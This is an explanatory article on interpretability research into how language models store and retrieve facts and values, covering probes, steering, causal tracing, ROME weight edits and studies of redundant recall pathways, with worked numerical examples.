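# Where language models hold world knowledge and values, and whether language explains what they can do

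## What does it mean to say that a language model encodes a fact or a value?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "The Golden Gate Bridge is in", it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and gives "San" most of the probability. Its developers ran an enormous quantity of text through an automatic procedure that adjusted billions of numbers until the predictions improved. This procedure, rather than a programmer, put the bridge's location somewhere in those numbers, along with whatever makes a chatbot decline to help with a burglary. Interpretability research is the study of where models store such things and in what form.

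Researchers often write that a model "encodes" something, but they use the word for at least three different claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Telling the claims apart first requires some knowledge of how a language model is built.

### The parts of a model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands of entries. What follows is mostly addition, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out. Each token position keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving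 out a rescaling step, one layer does this to the stream x:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention part consists of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position it can draw on (the current one and those before it). It turns the matches between the query and the keys into weights that sum to one, then brings over a weighted average of those positions' contents. The MLP part works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each with two vectors. If the stream matches the first vector, the neuron fires and adds the second to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fired. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical account of the field's findings, MLP layers hold more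 than two thirds of a model's parameters.

Suppose a model is given the text "The Golden Gate Bridge is in", and each word is one token. At the position of "Bridge", the stream starts as a vector for bridges in general. Attention heads add information from "Golden" and "Gate". An MLP layer combines the pieces into a representation of this particular bridge, and neurons that respond to the combination add associated information, including the city. (Beckmann and Queloz stress that this picture is idealised, since a concept rarely has its own neuron in real models.) At the last position, "in", a later head copies the city from the "Bridge" position. After the final layer, the unembedding, a second table, converts the vector at "in" into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. "San" gets the highest probability. The program appends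 it to the text and runs the model again to get "Francisco".

This computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries in the tables, the heads and the neurons' vectors. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes for this particular text, and they are gone afterwards.

Training begins with next-token prediction. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Many repetitions produce a base model, which continues any text in the same style. Post-training, a later and much shorter stage, uses example conversations and ratings of answers to turn the base model into an assistant.

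### Concepts as directions

An activation vector is a list of numbers with no labels to show what they represent. Most researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that how far a vector extends along that direction gives the strength of the concept.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the direction for "written in French" is (0.8, 0.6), the direction for "formal" is (−0.6, 0.8), and a passage produces the activations (1.8, 2.6). The passage's French score is 1.8 × 0.8 + 2.6 × 0.6 = 3.0, and its formality score is 1.8 × (−0.6) + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1.0. So the model represents the passage as strongly French and slightly formal, although neither 1.8 nor 2.6 means anything alone. Adding twice the "formal" direction moves the activations to (0.6, 4.2), which raises the formality score to 3.0 and leaves the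 French score at 3.0. A real model has far more concepts than dimensions, so its directions probably overlap somewhat, which is called superposition.

Whether the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on the version, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The strong version covers every feature a network uses, and it has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available models, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some features, and it is close to irrefutable because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a place inside it, a feature and a set of test data. Results do vary at that level. For example, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the step from a country to its capital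 is linear but the step from a company to its chief executive is not, a difference that correlates with how often the two names appear together in the training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" but keeps the linear methods because they often work over a useful range. That seems about right, since a direction is a good first guess about a concept but has to be checked each time.

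### Readable, used, stored

A property is *readable* if a simple procedure can recover it from the activations. The usual procedure is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations at some layer. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and test it on new ones. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on activations from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The probe correctly predicted whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer.

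Other tools for reading activations need no labels. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from a middle layer, which gives the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. It assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the output, which is only roughly true. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a list of numbers, typically 16 to 128 times longer than the vector, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of the numbers at zero. Each entry in the list is called a "feature", and many features respond to one recognisable thing. Features are appealing because researchers don't have to name a property in advance, but *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that they do not consistently beat a simple linear probe when researchers already know which property they are looking for.

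A property is *used* if changing it in the activations changes the model's behaviour to match. Researchers can test this by patching, which means replacing activations from one run with activations from another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas before it outputs "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model output "Sacramento".

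Steering, the other common test, adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Researchers typically average the activations over texts that show some trait, subtract the average over texts that show the opposite, and add a multiple of the difference. They can also increase the activation of a single sparse-autoencoder feature. Beckmann and Queloz recount the best-known case, in which Anthropic's researchers held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

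A property is *stored* if it persists in the weights. The bridge's location is stored, so it is available in a new conversation. If a user writes "My dog is called Biscuit", the name may be readable and used for the rest of that conversation, but it was never in the weights and disappears with the activations. Weight editing acts directly on storage by changing a small, chosen set of weights so that the model gives a different answer from then on, ideally leaving everything else intact.

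### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can succeed even if the model doesn't encode the property being tested. For example, a probe trained to label words as nouns or verbs may memorise the label for each word. The standard check is a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the probe again. A probe that does well on the random labels has memorised them. The gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task is called its "selectivity" (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

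If the probe passes, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing from BERT's last layer every direction that helped a linear probe find the starts of phrases, then measuring how well the model predicted words. Accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. (The figures are high because the model could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9%.) Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information, which a probe could read about as well as phrase starts, cut accuracy from 94% to 12%. This removed 585 directions, enough to hurt any model, but removing 585 at random left accuracy at 56%. So BERT's last step depends heavily on parts of speech and hardly at all on phrase starts, a difference the probe scores didn't show. Phrase starts may still matter in earlier layers, as the researchers acknowledge.

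A network can carry information it does not need for its task, and some of that information was there before it was trained on the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained older kinds of network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered verb tense from one such network 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Most of this tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a related comparison, probes on networks that started from random vectors scored about 60 to 63%, where chance is 50%.

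Newer models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google that they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They broke the probe into sparse-autoencoder features and compared the 100 that counted most for the probe with the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 were on both lists. Deleting shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers in a favourable setting, while deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Over five repetitions the averages were closer together, at 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. Features that mattered only to the probe therefore still affected the answers, but less than the shared features did.

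In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models through training, using published snapshots. A probe could read the target property almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot examined, at step 1,000 of 143,000. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push of the same size. Xun tried only the mildest kind of steering, one vector at one place, so stronger interventions might have worked. Still, the result shows that we can't assume, as is common, that a direction good for reading a property is also good for controlling it.

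A model that answers a question wrongly may still encode the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests this by pairing each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and scoring them all. It defines the model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that way of scoring, as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, the probe measured more knowledge than the outputs did in all three models tested, by 40% on average, from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

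However, the probe judged answers that had already been given to the model. This is closer to recognising a name than to recalling it, and people are better at recognition too. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) addresses another concern, that the probe computes the answer itself. Probes recovered correct sums with over 90% accuracy even where the model's output was wrong. The two numbers were readable in early layers but the sum only in deep ones, which suggests that the probes weren't just adding the numbers themselves. The model seems to have at least partly worked out the answer and then failed to output it.

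### Three senses of "linguistic"

Calling a model's knowledge "linguistic" can mean three different things. The knowledge can be *learned from language*, meaning that its source was text. It can be *held in words*, meaning that its internal format is word-like. Or it can be *tied to a wording*, meaning that the model can use it only in the phrasing or the language of the training text. For example, a model's knowledge of a poem is tied to its wording if the model can recite the poem from the first line but cannot answer questions about it.

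The position of a city on the map is quite different. Llama 2 learned from text alone. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark nonetheless found that a linear probe could recover the latitude and longitude of places from its activations, one of the results that Lee and colleagues list. The source was language. But the position takes the form of two quantities, and no word corresponds to each value. Nor does it hang on a particular sentence: the probe works from the activations for a place's name, with no statement about coordinates in the prompt. So here is a fact with the first property and, as far as the probe can tell, without the other two. (It is a finding about what is readable. Whether the model uses the coordinates is a separate matter, as with any probe.)

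The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responds to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to photographs, so it is not tied to a particular wording. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar internal pathways to process the same prompt in three languages. Neither finding shows whether the content is held in words. A representation shared by every language could still lie in what some researchers call the J-space, the part of the activations made of vectors tied to words the model is poised to output.

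### Knowing a value and acting on it

Encoding a value is more complicated than encoding a fact, because a model can know about a value without acting on it. An anthropologist can likewise describe an honour code in detail without being inclined to follow it. A model can store the fact that most people disapprove of reading a friend's diary, just as it stores the location of a bridge. But storing that fact doesn't determine whether the model will leave private files alone when it has access to someone's computer.

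The second question is about an evaluative disposition, a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others. This definition leaves open whether the model has feelings. Evidence of a disposition has to come from what the model does when it has a choice, preferably along with an intervention that changes the choice. A high mark on an ethics exam shows only that the model knows what the examiners approve of. A probe that separates honest acts from dishonest ones shows only that the distinction can be read from the model's internal states, which would be expected of any system that has to predict how characters in a novel will react to a lie.

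*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists refusal among the features for which researchers have found a single direction that reliably controls the behaviour. By the definitions above, the model uses this direction. That is not enough to call it a value, because the direction could reflect a tendency to avoid harm or just a habit of producing apologies after certain kinds of request. Distinguishing the two would require testing the model in cases where they would lead to different behaviour, such as when a harmful request looks harmless, or when preventing harm takes some action other than refusing.

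The definition also requires a disposition to be stable. A prompt that tells the model to be blunt changes its behaviour only while the prompt is present, whereas a disposition in the full sense is stored in the model. A stored disposition may still appear in some settings and not in others, so a single test can easily miss it or overstate it.

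## How does a language model look up a fact?

When a language model reads "Beats Music is owned by", it outputs "Apple". The prompt gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the missing attribute from its weights. On the standard account, this happens much as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. MLP layers add attributes at the subject's last token, "Music". Attention heads then bring information about the relation to the last position, "by", a step that example left out. Later heads use this information to pick out the owner rather than some other attribute, and copy it to "by".

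Researchers developed this account between 2020 and 2023, mostly by studying GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models. It is still the best place to start, though it doesn't fully describe some newer models.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the vector that a neuron matches against the stream its key and the vector that it adds its value. ("Transformer" is the name for the layered design that these models share, and a feed-forward layer is an MLP layer.) If neuron i has key kᵢ and value vᵢ, the layer's output for a stream x is

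MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

where f sets negative matches to zero. A dictionary returns one entry for one word. This sum instead mixes the values of all the neurons whose keys match, in proportion to how well they match. (These keys have nothing to do with the keys that attention heads compute.)

To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 training passages that activated it most and found at least one pattern that occurred in three or more of them. Neurons in the lower layers responded mostly to wording, such as passages that end in "substitutes". Neurons in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

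The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into scores for output tokens and checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. The match rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and then rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A single neuron usually didn't determine a layer's output. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

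So an MLP layer works like a memory, but it doesn't have a separate neuron for each fact. Beckmann and Queloz describe a stored fact as a learned connection between features, such as one for Michael Jordan and one for basketball player. This connection can run through many neurons. Neurons may still be a reasonable unit to study. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to do too many unrelated things, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as the features sparse autoencoders produce.

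### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how a fact gets from these layers to the output. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

They used the logit lens to see which output tokens scored highest for the vector at the subject's last token in each layer. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". To measure this enrichment roughly, they counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer had acted, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

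Most of the increase came from the MLP layers. Setting the output of early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. However, the measure counts associations, which are not always facts. The tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

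The model then has to select one attribute from this mixture. To see when that happens, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the subject, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this drop occurred at earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject's attributes do, so it can guide the choice among them.

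Attention heads seem to make that choice. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top token was the model's eventual answer. MLP layers did this for 31.3%. At the subject's position, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, and the attention layer moved it to first, so the heads were not simply copying the strongest attribute there.

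Attention heads appear to store at least some of the knowledge themselves, rather than only moving facts stored in the MLP layers. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map a token of the subject's name to the answer in 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Some heads contain hundreds of such mappings.

### Causal tracing

The evidence that first drew attention to the subject's last token came a year earlier, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

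1. In the clean run, the model outputs "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation vector, at one position and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

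The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring a single clean vector recovers much of the lost probability while everything around it is still corrupted, that vector must carry information that matters for the answer.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector at the last position of the prompt, in the final layers, brought the answer back, as expected, since the output is computed there. The new finding was that restoring a vector at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, also helped. At layer 15, this recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop.

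The researchers then restored only the output of the MLP layers or only that of the attention layers. Restoring one layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers 1.6. They also restored a vector in a low layer while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values, and the vector lost its effect. Early vectors at the subject therefore matter because of what later MLP layers do with them. Results were similar in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with a somewhat larger role for attention in the first layers.

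Attention plays an even larger role in some newer models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. The GPT and Llama models mostly followed the original pattern. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers at the subject's last token also had a large effect.

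The follow-up tests on these models disagreed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, holding the most important attention layers at their corrupted values removed only 8% of the effect, while doing the same to the MLP layers removed 84%. But when the researchers set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, early attention mattered a great deal. Choe and colleagues trust the second test more because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer, and they conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. But early attention also assembles a name from its parts, such as "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", so blocking it would harm recall even if every fact were in the MLP layers.

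### Editing one fact

Causal tracing changes activations, so it can show which computations a model uses but not what its weights store. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to edit a model's weights to change a fact it had learned, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

An MLP layer contains two matrices. One determines how strongly each neuron fires, and the other, W, turns the list of firing strengths into the layer's output. ROME treats W as the memory. The key k is the whole list of firing strengths for a subject, rather than one neuron's vector, and the value v = Wk is the layer's whole output, so a fact can be spread over many neurons.

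Suppose W already stores many pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. If W fits these pairs with the smallest total squared error, it satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), we want a matrix W′ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while giving W′k\* = v\* exactly. The standard method for minimising under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term with an unknown vector Λ:

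W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, gives (W′ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this becomes

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Substituting this into W′k\* = v\* fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The numerator is the gap between the output we want and W's current output. The change to W is "rank one", meaning that it is a column multiplied by a row. C is the covariance of the keys, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. It measures how far typical keys extend in each direction.

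A small example shows what such an edit does. Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and suppose we want the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The edited matrix is

W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). It overlaps with (1, 0) by 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 times as much. If (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) stood for two similar buildings, an edit that changed the first building's location to Paris would also shift the second's part of the way there.

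The covariance can reduce this spillover, but only for common keys. Suppose keys along (0.6, 0.8) carry ten times the weight in C of keys at right angles to them. The same calculation then gives about (0.51, 0.89) for (0.6, 0.8), which is close to the original output. But this worsens the result for (0, 1), which now returns about (0.64, 0.36).

In a real model, ROME also has to find k\* and v\*. It gets k\* by placing each of 50 short random texts before the subject and averaging the neurons' firing strengths at the subject's last token. To find v\*, it searches for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes it as a tower.

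Meng and colleagues tested this on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, making one edit at a time. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose old answer was still right, the model preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary training on the new fact did worse, scoring 87.9% on rephrased prompts and 40.4% on similar subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie invented the first vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in the same field as before.

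The edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, as the tracing results had suggested, though *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether tracing finds where a fact is stored. The edits also work in only one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change which landmark the model names when asked for the iconic landmark in Seattle. The algebra is not specific to transformers, since any matrix can act as a memory in this sense. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same formula to a language model with a different design.

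Overlap between keys also limits how many facts a layer can hold. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, compare an MLP to a Hebbian memory, which stores each pair by adding the matrix vkᵀ to a running total. When such a memory receives the key kᵢ, it returns

vᵢ (kᵢ · kᵢ) + the sum, over all other stored pairs j, of vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ).

The first term is the right answer and the rest is "cross-talk" from overlapping keys. Garcia and colleagues prove that an MLP can be rewritten as a memory of this type, with a more complicated measure of overlap in place of the dot product. They also build MLPs directly from a list of facts. For randomly spread keys and values, the right answer beats every rival by at least

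1 − c √(F log F / (m d)),

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the length of the vectors and c a constant. More facts bring more cross-talk, and a larger layer can absorb more of it. A bare win is not enough inside a transformer, because attention delivers an imprecise key and the right answer has to survive the error.

This suggests that one could instead edit facts by building a new MLP from the corrected list and swapping it in. In small transformers made for the purpose, this worked almost perfectly even when 10% of the facts changed, while earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30%. But nobody has a complete list of the facts in a commercial model's MLP layers, so the method can't yet be used on those models.

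### When one fact leads to another

Some questions involve two facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can look up the state and then its capital, or it can rely on a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both at once.

The replacement model used to trace this computation stands in for the MLP layers and has 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that push the model to output the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital features together activate a feature for outputting "Austin".

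The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the push towards a capital remained, and the model output the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the push towards a capital, the model output something that wasn't a capital. Swapping Texas for California had changed the output to "Sacramento". These results are hard to explain if the model only had a direct association from Dallas to Austin.

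Two-step recall depends on the order of the layers. Within one pass through the model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so Texas has to be available before the layers that look up its capital run. The model couldn't use a fact stored only in its early layers for the second step, because those layers run before the first step is finished.

The Dallas example shows that two-step recall happens, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. On the standard account, this selection is a large part of the lookup.

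### Facts learned in fine-tuning

The facts in these experiments came from the model's original training. Developers can add newer ones by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of texts. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model retrieves facts learned this way.

Patching is poorly suited to this question because it replaces the whole vector at a position. At the last position, that vector contains both the information retrieved there and all the information carried over from earlier positions. Dynamic weight grafting replaces weights instead. Researchers fine-tune a copy of a model on new facts, then run the original with the copy's weights at chosen token positions or in chosen parts of the layers. If the model outputs the new fact, those weights at those positions were enough to retrieve it.

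They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on about 10,000 short texts about invented films with real actors. The test prompts named one actor and asked for the co-star, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The results showed two pathways:

- In *enrichment*, the fine-tuned weights act while the model reads the first actor's name and add the new information there. Ordinary weights can extract it later.
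- In *recall*, the fine-tuned weights act at the last position, just before the answer, and retrieve the fact even though the original weights processed the name.

Each pathway was sometimes enough on its own. Using the fine-tuned weights at both places nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else gave almost no correct answers. Enrichment is familiar from the standard account, but recall at the last position is less so. This recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in Pythia and GPT-2 XL, so the standard account may partly reflect which models researchers happened to study first.

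To find which parts of the layers recall a fact, Nief and colleagues compared two fine-tuned copies of a model. The first was trained on each pair of actors in both orders. The second was trained only on the order that the test did not use, so it learned the form of the task but could not give the answer, since models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned. In Gemma and Llama 3, the researchers moved weights from the first copy into the second at the last position. Moving the MLP layers and the matrix that writes the attention heads' results into the stream was nearly enough for the second copy to recall the answer. The weights that decide where the heads attend made little difference, as long as they suited the task.

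This differs from the 2023 results, in which Geva and colleagues found that removing attention did more damage than removing MLP layers. The two findings are compatible because removing attention cuts the last position off from the subject, which would ruin the answer wherever the fact was stored. Grafting leaves that connection in place and tests which weights contain the new fact. Still, the grafting experiments mostly used invented facts in uniform sentences. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two positions mattered, but each pathway alone was weaker.

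Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use facts it already has. The prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?" never mentions nationality, so the model has to work out from the examples that it needs Curie's nationality, then look it up. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) analysed mathematically how a transformer with one attention head and one MLP layer learns to do this through fine-tuning.

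The model's MLP layer stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer. Given any two, it returns the third, so the model can use the same memory twice. It first combines subjects with answers to get the relation, which it outputs as an intermediate step, and then combines the relation with the new subject to get the answer. The memory stays fixed during fine-tuning, so the model learns only where to attend.

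Attention adds the examples together, and the sum may not preserve which person goes with which country. Suppose the head gives a weight of 0.25 to each of Einstein, Germany, Newton and England. The MLP layer in this construction scores a relation by adding the weights within each pair that the relation links, squaring the sums and adding the squares. Nationality scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, but a relation that linked Einstein to England and Newton to Germany would score the same. If the head instead gives 0.4 each to Einstein and Germany and 0.1 each to Newton and England, nationality scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and the swapped relation scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning produces this pattern of equal weights within a pair and different weights across pairs.

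It also takes few training examples. The number needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts, and eight were often enough in the experiments. The same attention pattern appeared when the MLP layer had learned its facts in training instead of having them built in. But the training examples included the name of the relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, the one-layer model in the proof cannot get more than a third of the answers right.

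## Is each fact kept in one place?

Causal tracing and ROME's edits both pointed to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, which suggested that those layers store facts. If they do, a fact that tracing locates in layer 18, for example, should be easier to change there than at layer 6.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers 4 to 9 that ROME and a related method usually edit. The researchers edited facts at nine different layers and measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), but at most layers there was almost no correlation. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the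 tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, the researchers found the same mismatch with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. In this task, the edit has to make the model output the true answer even though noise has blurred the subject. Tracing helped predict success on this task, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

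A successful edit at some layer doesn't show that the layer held the original fact, just as a clerk at any sorting office on a parcel's route can change its label without having written the first address. In a comment on *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a study of how a model recalls athletes' sports, Neel Nanda argues that ROME inserts "louder" facts that drown out the old ones. On this view, the old fact may still be in the weights after the edit.

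The mismatch undermines the inference that a fact is stored wherever an activation mattered or an edit worked. Tracing still shows which activations carried the information the model needed in a particular run. The experiments also compared MLP layers only with one another, so they don't count against the view that MLP layers hold most facts.

### Several layers and more than one route

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a subject has to pass through before the model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

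They first looked for the layer by which the model has finished processing the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and copied them into every later layer, so that the name got no further processing. They then found the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the answer "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

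The researchers then tested which of the layers up to that point were necessary. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates, for whom the model answers "English", and saved the activations. Then they passed Merkel's vectors through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers Gates's vectors. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for processing Merkel. They started at the embedding, made the longest jump that preserved the answer, and repeated this from the new layer. In their illustration, Merkel's vectors go from the embedding straight to layer 4, and from there to layer 8.

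A single layer was rarely enough. The average path used about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than Llama, because 79% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33% of Llama's. The average path skipped two layers in Qwen and 0.7 in Llama.

The researchers then let the search end at any depth, and it found a second path for 80% of the Llama prompts and 83% of the Qwen prompts. These paths were longer, made bigger jumps and ended much later, at about layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the start of the first path also worked when joined to the end of the second, which gave a third path. The search didn't try every combination of layers, so there may be many more paths.

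This redundancy could explain why edits work in so many places. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by interfering with a necessary step in processing the subject, wherever the knowledge is stored. But they found the second paths by disrupting the model's usual processing. They acknowledge that the model may not ordinarily use these paths, and that the paths could be left over from training.

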